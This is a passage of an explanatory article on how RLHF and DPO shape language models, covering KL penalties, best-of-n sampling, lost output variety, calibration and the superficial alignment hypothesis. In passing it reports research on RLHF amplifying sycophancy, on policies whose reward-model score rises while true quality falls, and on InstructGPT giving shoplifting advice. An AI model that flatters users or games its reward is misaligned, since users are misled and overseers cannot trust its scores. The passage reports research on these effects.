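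Answers that keep some probability can still become very rare. In the last row of the table, A and B both remain possible, but C appears more than 99.9% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak penalty, the target distribution tends to concentrate on few answers. Equal rewards don't correct an existing imbalance, because two equally rewarded answers keep their starting relative odds. If one was 1,000 times more common than the other at the start, it remains 1,000 times more common.

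*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without the penalty, the variety of a model's answers kept falling during training. With it, the model kept some variety but became less accurate on the training problems. The trade was worthwhile when the starting model was already capable, but a weak starting model needed to be able to change more.

Another reason for the penalty, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that it keeps the policy near the kind of answers that the reward model scores accurately. When the policy moves far from such answers, the true quality of its output can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising.

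### The solution as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule revises probabilities in light of evidence by multiplying each prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and then rescaling so that the total is 1. The ideal policy π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the starting model π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the revised distribution, or posterior.

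A filtering procedure makes this concrete. Take the three answers with β = 1 and subtract 2 from every reward, which changes nothing in the solution but makes the highest reward 0. Now let the starting model write 1,000 drafts, and keep each draft with probability exp(r). On average:

- A appears 600 times, and 14% of the drafts survive, leaving 81.
- B appears 300 times, and 37% survive, leaving 110.
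- C appears 100 times, and all of them survive.

About 291 drafts remain, of which 28% are A, 38% are B and 34% are C, the same proportions as under the ideal policy. Training is meant to give the model these probabilities, so that it can write one draft instead of generating many and discarding most of them.

This reading explains where the penalty comes from. Without it, the objective contains no prior, so nothing in it preserves what the starting model learned about how people write. The reading also separates two ways training can fail. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward doesn't match what people want, or the algorithm may fail to reach a good target.

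In this analogy, though, a high reward is evidence that raters would like an answer, not that the answer is true. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and other settings.

### Which traits become more common

Developers usually care less about individual answers than about traits such as length, tone or accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact rule for how these change. They developed it to study sycophancy, but it covers any measurable trait. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value in their paper means a weak penalty here. With β as the size of the penalty, the rule is

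E*[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β))/Z

where g measures the trait, E* is its average under the ideal policy and E₀ its average under the starting model. Cov₀ is the covariance under the starting model, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, it goes along with a high value of exp(r/β).

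The proof starts from the average of g under the ideal policy, which is E₀[g·exp(r/β)]/Z, where Z = E₀[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting E₀[g] leaves the covariance of g and exp(r/β), divided by Z.

Suppose A, B and C are 50, 100 and 200 words long, and the starting model's answers average 80 words. With β = 1, the covariance is about 87. Dividing it by Z = 2.15 gives an increase of 40 words, so the ideal policy's answers average 120 words. This can happen even if the raters didn't care about length, since they may have preferred complete answers, which happened to be longer.

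For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change also depends on how common the trait was. If p is its starting share, the change is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the trait and m₀ the average among those without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when nearly all answers, or almost none, have the trait. Reward therefore acts most strongly on habits about which the starting model is undecided.

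When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is almost linear in r, and the change is close to Cov₀(g, r)/β. Whether a trait becomes more common then depends only on whether answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can dominate the change and even reverse its direction.

For example, let half of the starting model's answers be short, all with a reward of 1. The other half are long, and 90% of those have a reward of 0 while 10% have a reward of 5. Long answers have a lower average reward, 0.5, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect their share to fall. With β = 5, it falls slightly, from 50% to 49%. With β = 1, it rises to 85%, because the long answers with a reward of 5 gain so much probability.

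If the trait is the reward itself, then for small changes the gain in average reward is about the variance of the reward divided by β, and the KL divergence is about the variance divided by 2β². The gain is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF experiments had found roughly this pattern throughout training, and they considered it unexplained. The approximation explains the pattern only near the start of training.

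### Direct preference optimisation

The ideal policy has a simple formula, but it is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, removes it algebraically.

Rearranging the solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

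r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both contain the same β·ln Z, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·ln(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − β·ln(π*(B)/π₀(B)))

The three-answer example confirms this. With β = 1, the probability of C rose from 0.10 to 0.343, a log ratio of 1.23, and that of B rose from 0.30 to 0.379, a log ratio of 0.23. The log ratios differ by 1, which is the gap between the two answers' rewards.

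Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and fit the policy itself to raters' choices. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β·ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β·ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the reward model's loss, but replaces the score with β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. At the start, the two models are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance that either answer is preferred. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted to be larger when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer higher. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate into poor text.

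DPO needs no value function and generates no answers during training, which makes it much simpler to run than PPO. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier of positive sentiment supplied the true reward, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, human judges preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time.

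These results show that DPO can optimise the objective well, but they are weaker evidence that it beats PPO in general. The models had at most 6 billion parameters. On dialogue, the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model Pythia-2.8B, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. GPT-4, which served as a judge, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers also asked it which summary was more concise.

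PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution but learn from different data. PPO scores the policy's latest answers, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of answers that another model may have written. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger proportion. If the data contain only one judgement per pair, as they usually do, widening this gap always reduces the loss. A larger β then slows the model's drift from the reference model but doesn't set a point where it ends, so the result depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

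### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This too produces a new distribution over answers, and KL divergence can measure how much it differs from the original.

The standard formula for that divergence is

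KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and selects the one with the highest reward. If u is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the other n − 1 draws all score no higher with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one selected, so best-of-n multiplies the answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor over selected answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

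The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The value grows slowly because no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. The developer needs at least 1,000 drafts per request to make a rare answer 1,000 times as likely.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact result, is only an upper limit. In their simplest counterexample, the model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n drafts, which is usually true for an essay but may not be for a yes-or-no question.

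In the three-answer example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. The average reward is 1.21, and the true divergence is 0.52 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. The exponential tilt would reach an average reward of about 1.26 at the same divergence, so best-of-n comes close to the ideal trade-off between reward and divergence without any training. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off than reinforcement learning.

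Best-of-n follows a similar covariance rule. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes the average of a trait by n·Cov₀(g, u^(n−1)) when each individual answer is improbable. Only the ranking of answers matters, so an answer that wins by a large margin gets no more weight than one that barely wins.

Best-of-n sampling requires the model to generate n answers to every request for as long as it is in use. Rafailov and colleagues found that the benefit for dialogue levelled off at around 128 answers and judged the method impractical even for moderate n. Developers can avoid this repeated generation by training a model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

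### Where real training departs from the ideal

PPO approaches the ideal policy only if it runs long enough, and developers stop it early. Stopping early has a large effect when β is small, because the ideal policy is then far from the starting model. Two models trained with the same reward and β can therefore behave differently if one trained for longer.

Sampling also limits the shift, because the algorithm learns only from answers the policy writes, while the formula reweights every possible answer. If the policy would write a particular excellent answer only once in ten million tries, InstructGPT's 256,000 samples would probably not have included it, and its high reward would have had no effect.

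The KL divergence is estimated from samples during training, and small programming choices can change its effect. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the two most common estimates and two ways of using each. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, as in InstructGPT, produces updates that are correct on average, but if the same quantity is put directly into the loss, its effect averages out to zero.

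GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, puts a different estimate of the penalty into the loss. This biases the updates, so GRPO does not optimise the intended objective. Researchers tested the effect by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training with the biased updates remained stable, but models trained with unbiased updates performed better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. The rewards came from checking answers rather than from raters, but the penalty works the same way in RLHF.

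The formula also treats each prompt separately and lets every probability change freely. A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so raising the probability of a polite reply to one prompt makes polite replies to other prompts more likely. This is why training on 31,000 prompts can improve answers to prompts the model has never seen, and why habits also spread to answers where no rater asked for them.

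Shared parameters can prevent a model from representing the ideal policy, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that mark each answer simply as valid or invalid. The ideal policy would give only valid answers while keeping their original variety. Without it, the choice is between a varied policy that sometimes gives invalid answers and a narrow one that rarely does. As β shrinks, any advantage in validity eventually outweighs the loss of variety, so training drifts towards a few reliably valid answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and does not specify how small β must be for a given model.

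## What changes in the model's behaviour

Preference training has some welcome effects, such as the ability to follow instructions in French after training almost entirely in English. It can also lower the model's scores on standard tests, make its answers less varied and make it more confident than its accuracy justifies.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned with supervised learning but not reinforcement learning. This baseline makes it possible to see what reinforcement learning added.

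The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of good answers, which two researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of this gain, since the contractors also preferred the fine-tuned model to GPT-3 prompted with examples. But reinforcement learning also contributed a good deal, since they preferred the largest InstructGPT to the fine-tuned model about 73% of the time.

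Customers had written most of these test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. It also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

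InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at keeping to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On "closed" tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of its answers contained invented content, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

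The results for toxic language were more mixed. When the models were instructed to answer respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when they were instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had mainly become better at following instructions. It also gave shoplifting advice to a user who asked for it, which is consistent with contractors having been told to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data.

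OpenAI tested for bias by checking whether models assigned equal probability to paired sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3. When it was instructed to be respectful, its probabilities became more lopsided, which the test counts as more bias. The researchers saw no clear pattern in which sentences were given higher probability, and suggest that the instructed model was more certain of its outputs, whether or not they were stereotyped.

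### Instructions that raters hardly covered

InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it concerned code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

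These are hand-picked examples, and OpenAI did not measure how often the behaviour occurred. The transfer was also incomplete, since a Swedish version of the frog prompt produced a story written mostly in English.

Raters could not have taught the model French or programming through so few examples, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised instruction-following to subjects where it had little direct supervision. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. It answered the question about the list on about half of its attempts, and fine-tuning made that response more dependable.

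Unhelpful habits can spread in the same way. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The contractors' instructions had probably encouraged this kind of hedging. The model also failed to learn some good habits. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories instead of challenging the premise. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for it to learn to challenge them.

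To find out whether this generalisation came from supervised fine-tuning or from RLHF, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used versions of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. RLHF produced better summaries than supervised fine-tuning on both, but quality fell by about the same amount for the two methods on news. In a harder test of instruction-following, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another, the RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the fine-tuned model's. RLHF may therefore help most when users' requests differ most from the training data.

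### The benchmarks that fell

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. Scores dropped on SQuAD (reading comprehension), DROP (reasoning about numbers and other details in a passage), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a description), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" because it gives developers a reason to prefer the untuned model.

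Their remedy, which they named PPO-ptx, was to mix updates on ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) + γ·E[ln π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much that text counts. The added term reduced the losses on all of the affected benchmarks, and on HellaSwag the model ended up ahead of GPT-3. It remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before, so the fix cost little in preference, although it doubled the training time.

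Strengthening the KL penalty preserved old abilities less well than adding pretraining updates. Raising the penalty coefficient β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring drift from the original GPT-3, instead of from the fine-tuned model, made little difference. A plausible reason the penalty worked less well is that it only compares probabilities on answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining updates directly protect the model's handling of other text.

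Besides the alignment tax, the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists a narrower spread of answers and a loss of calibration as side effects. Later research has examined both more closely.

### Answers become more alike

Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, using a separate language model to compare the summaries' meanings, and checking how often the summaries contradicted one another. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the fine-tuned model's on the first two measures, but not meaningfully different on the third.

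Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model uses a common style whatever the input. The reward model alone cannot explain this, because variety across posts stayed about the same or rose on the first two measures when the researchers used the reward model only for best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model.

Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty coefficient, β, reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries, although in theory it should preserve variety. They found no meaningful loss of variety in their instruction-following models, but they suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, could not detect it in long answers.

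*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs, fell continuously during RLHF.

### Which stage narrows the range

Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined each training stage separately using Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

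| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost most of its output variety in supervised fine-tuning, when it imitated answers from two other models. This left little variety for preference training by DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than it had from Think, and the two versions ended at a similar level.

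This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can cause much of the damage, and that the breadth of its examples matters. It is less direct evidence about human raters, because some of Instruct's preference pairs came from AI judges and the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a lower randomness setting than recommended for the base model.

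Other studies reach different conclusions about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently make a model's answers less varied. Depending on the model and data, answers could start out less or more varied than the target, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to it in either case.

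How much variety a model appears to lose also depends on the measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) instead measured how predictable a story is to another language model. They collected 1,389 very short stories from successive versions of two models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. When scored with an unrelated base model, the stories were 9% and 25% less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning, with no further drop after DPO. When scored with each family's own fully trained model, however, they became still more predictable after DPO. In these two families, supervised fine-tuning made the writing more conventional, and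 preference training then strengthened a style particular to each family.

### Raters' preference for typical text

Optimisation can narrow a model's answers even when the reward is perfect, as the three-answer example showed. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds another cause, which is in the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour conventional text over an equally good but unusual alternative.

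One study used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. This held with two different base models.

Suppose the reward for an answer is its true value plus α times the logarithm of its starting probability, where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

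π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Without the bias, a joke about coffee that starts out twice as likely as an equally good one stays twice as likely. If α equals β, the odds become 4 to 1, and if α is five times β, they become 64 to 1. A small preference among raters can therefore make one joke crowd out the rest when the KL penalty is weak. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the model would only learn the preference more precisely.

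Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more probable under a base model, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers could be a preference for clear writing.

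Models from different companies may also converge on the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%. The answers without a river contained many other images. Of the 12 topics they tried, time also produced some of the least varied answers.

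Their more serious objection is that the original study judged how similar the answers were by comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20–32% of those pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody had collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river, so it is unknown how much of this convergence is specific to AI. Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows how much RLHF contributed.

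### When variety returns, and when it is unwanted

Users can recover much of the lost variety by changing how they ask. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers at once and state a probability for each, a technique they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Models that kept naming California or Texas when asked for a US state gave a wider range of states with this technique. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large body of pretraining text.

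Asking a model to state probabilities may not be what increases the variety of its answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers without probabilities worked about as well or better. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered about 90% of them within 50 tries when asked for a full list, and 84% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the two requests produced nearly equal results. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes in prompting reliably increased variety.

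The prompting studies show that some changes at the time of use help restore variety, but not for someone who asks an ordinary question once and gets the most typical answer. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety occurs in training and that changes at the time of use cannot repair it on their own. They tested a different change, stopping Think from writing out its reasoning, which lowered accuracy without restoring variety.

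For many tasks, a loss of variety is what the user wants. A base model's answers to a programming problem vary partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues accounted for this by measuring variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the lost variety came from a narrower range of correct solutions. The share was 57–64% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following precise formatting instructions. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models keep more variety than other models when only high-quality answers are counted.

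In fiction, an AI judge preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories varied about 63% less in meaning. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Someone reading a single story benefits from the training, but a teacher who receives 30 stories written with the same model may notice how similar they are. The loss of variety is more troubling for questions about contested values. On PRISM, a collection of such prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the measure cannot show which points of view disappeared.

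Developers also gain less from asking a model the same question repeatedly when its answers are similar. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the same procedure lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

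### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to an answer. Pretrained models are typically well calibrated, but OpenAI's GPT-4 became poorly calibrated after RLHF. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces the first observation of this problem to GPT-4 in 2023.

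RLHF can make a model overconfident while improving its accuracy. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, the starting model gives A a probability of 70% and A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model always scores A one point higher than the other answer and β is 0.5, the ideal policy raises A's probability to about 95%. The model is now overconfident, because A is still right only 70% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 58% to 68% because it samples A, the answer more likely to be right, more often.

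*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the same explanation in general terms, that the objective puts very high probability on the preferred option whether or not the model is likely to be right. Rewarding what raters like does not separately train the model to report its uncertainty accurately.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline in calibration to instruction tuning as well as RLHF, and partly to the conversational format. Tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from the user. Most benchmarks add to the problem by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which favours guessing. Sycophancy can also distort confidence when a model becomes more or less sure in order to agree with the user.

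Models remain overconfident when their rewards come from an automatic check instead of human raters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap exceeded 0.3 in every model tested, mostly because the models were overconfident, and training on verifiable rewards made the overconfidence worse.

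A model can learn to write cautious sentences, like InstructGPT's about the pumpkin, while its probabilities become more extreme. A user who sees only the text cannot directly tell that this has happened. Developers can correct the probabilities, at least in part. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes another round of fine-tuning, after RLHF or DPO, that brought the models' confidence back into line with their accuracy without making them perform worse.

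## Whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

InstructGPT's French came from pretraining, and some researchers think that most of what a chat model can do also comes from pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They propose that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has already seen it should use with people. On this view, a base model that responds to a question with more questions may already know the answer.

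The word "alignment" in the name covers all post-training. Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or verifiable rewards, so it applies to RLHF only to the extent that preference training works the same way.

### Few examples, few parameters and a prompt

If post-training mostly selects a style, a small amount of it should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA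 model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

LIMA's results are strong evidence that a few good examples can produce a competent chat model. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, because DaVinci003, the RLHF-trained model in the comparison, started from a different pretrained model. Human preferences had also entered LIMA's training data, since Zhou and colleagues picked Stack Exchange answers that users had voted up. The 1,000 examples also left gaps in safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and LIMA responded safely to just six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

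A second kind of evidence comes from changing very few of a model's parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a small adjustment to its weight matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here W is an original matrix, and U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. Reinforcement learning with 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

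The gain depends on the baseline. In another set of experiments, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raised that to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters could change. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Their model had already been through instruction tuning, the reward came from checking answers, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same effect.

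The third approach leaves the model unchanged. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens describing a helpful assistant and giving three sample answers. They put it before each request to a base model, and OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74, while the version Meta had trained with RLHF averaged 4.67. The prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's average from 2.90 to 4.33, but the RLHF version scored 4.47. Most of the remaining difference was in safety. Using eight sample answers nearly closed the safety gap but lowered the scores for every other quality.

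The sample answers followed ChatGPT's style, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a short summary. The prompt therefore passed on some of what OpenAI had learned from its raters. Lin and colleagues also advise that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require training.

One way to see what RLHF changes is to have a tuned model write answers and check how the base model ranks each token. In one such test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its first three at 92.2%. The tokens that the base model ranked low were often words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while facts such as the name of a dog breed usually matched. But the base model ranked each token based on everything the tuned model had written up to that point. It might never have written that opening itself,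 and one different word early on can lead to a different answer.

### Why more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that chat is too easy a test. They fine-tuned base models from three families on sets of up to 10,000 examples and measured their performance in mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores kept rising with more data, approximately as a power law:

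P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6.

GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the models trained on more examples.

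They trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to mathematics problems, it preferred the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. A reward model trained on judgements like these would favour the less accurate model. The evidence from LIMA and from Lin and colleagues' prompt also rests on judges' impressions of answers, so it may overstate how much ability a few examples bring out.

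However, Raghavendra and colleagues argue against a stronger claim than the one in *LIMA*. They take the hypothesis to mean that all knowledge comes from pretraining and that a few examples bring a model to its best possible performance. *LIMA* says that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, and predicts only that a small set of examples would be enough. Rising scores refute the stronger claim, but they do not show that the model is learning something new. A model that solves a type of problem once in ten attempts can score much higher just by becoming more consistent.

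It is clearer that training can add new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended, and found that fine-tuning could teach the model these facts. A model first trained on multi-step questions used the new facts better than the base model did. Supervised examples can state facts, but a reward cannot because it is only a number.

### Measuring what is missing as the length of a program

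The dispute continued partly because nobody had said how much training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. A task consists of possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

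C(T_δ) = min{length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ}

The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min{length(P) : score(P, using θ) ≥ δ}

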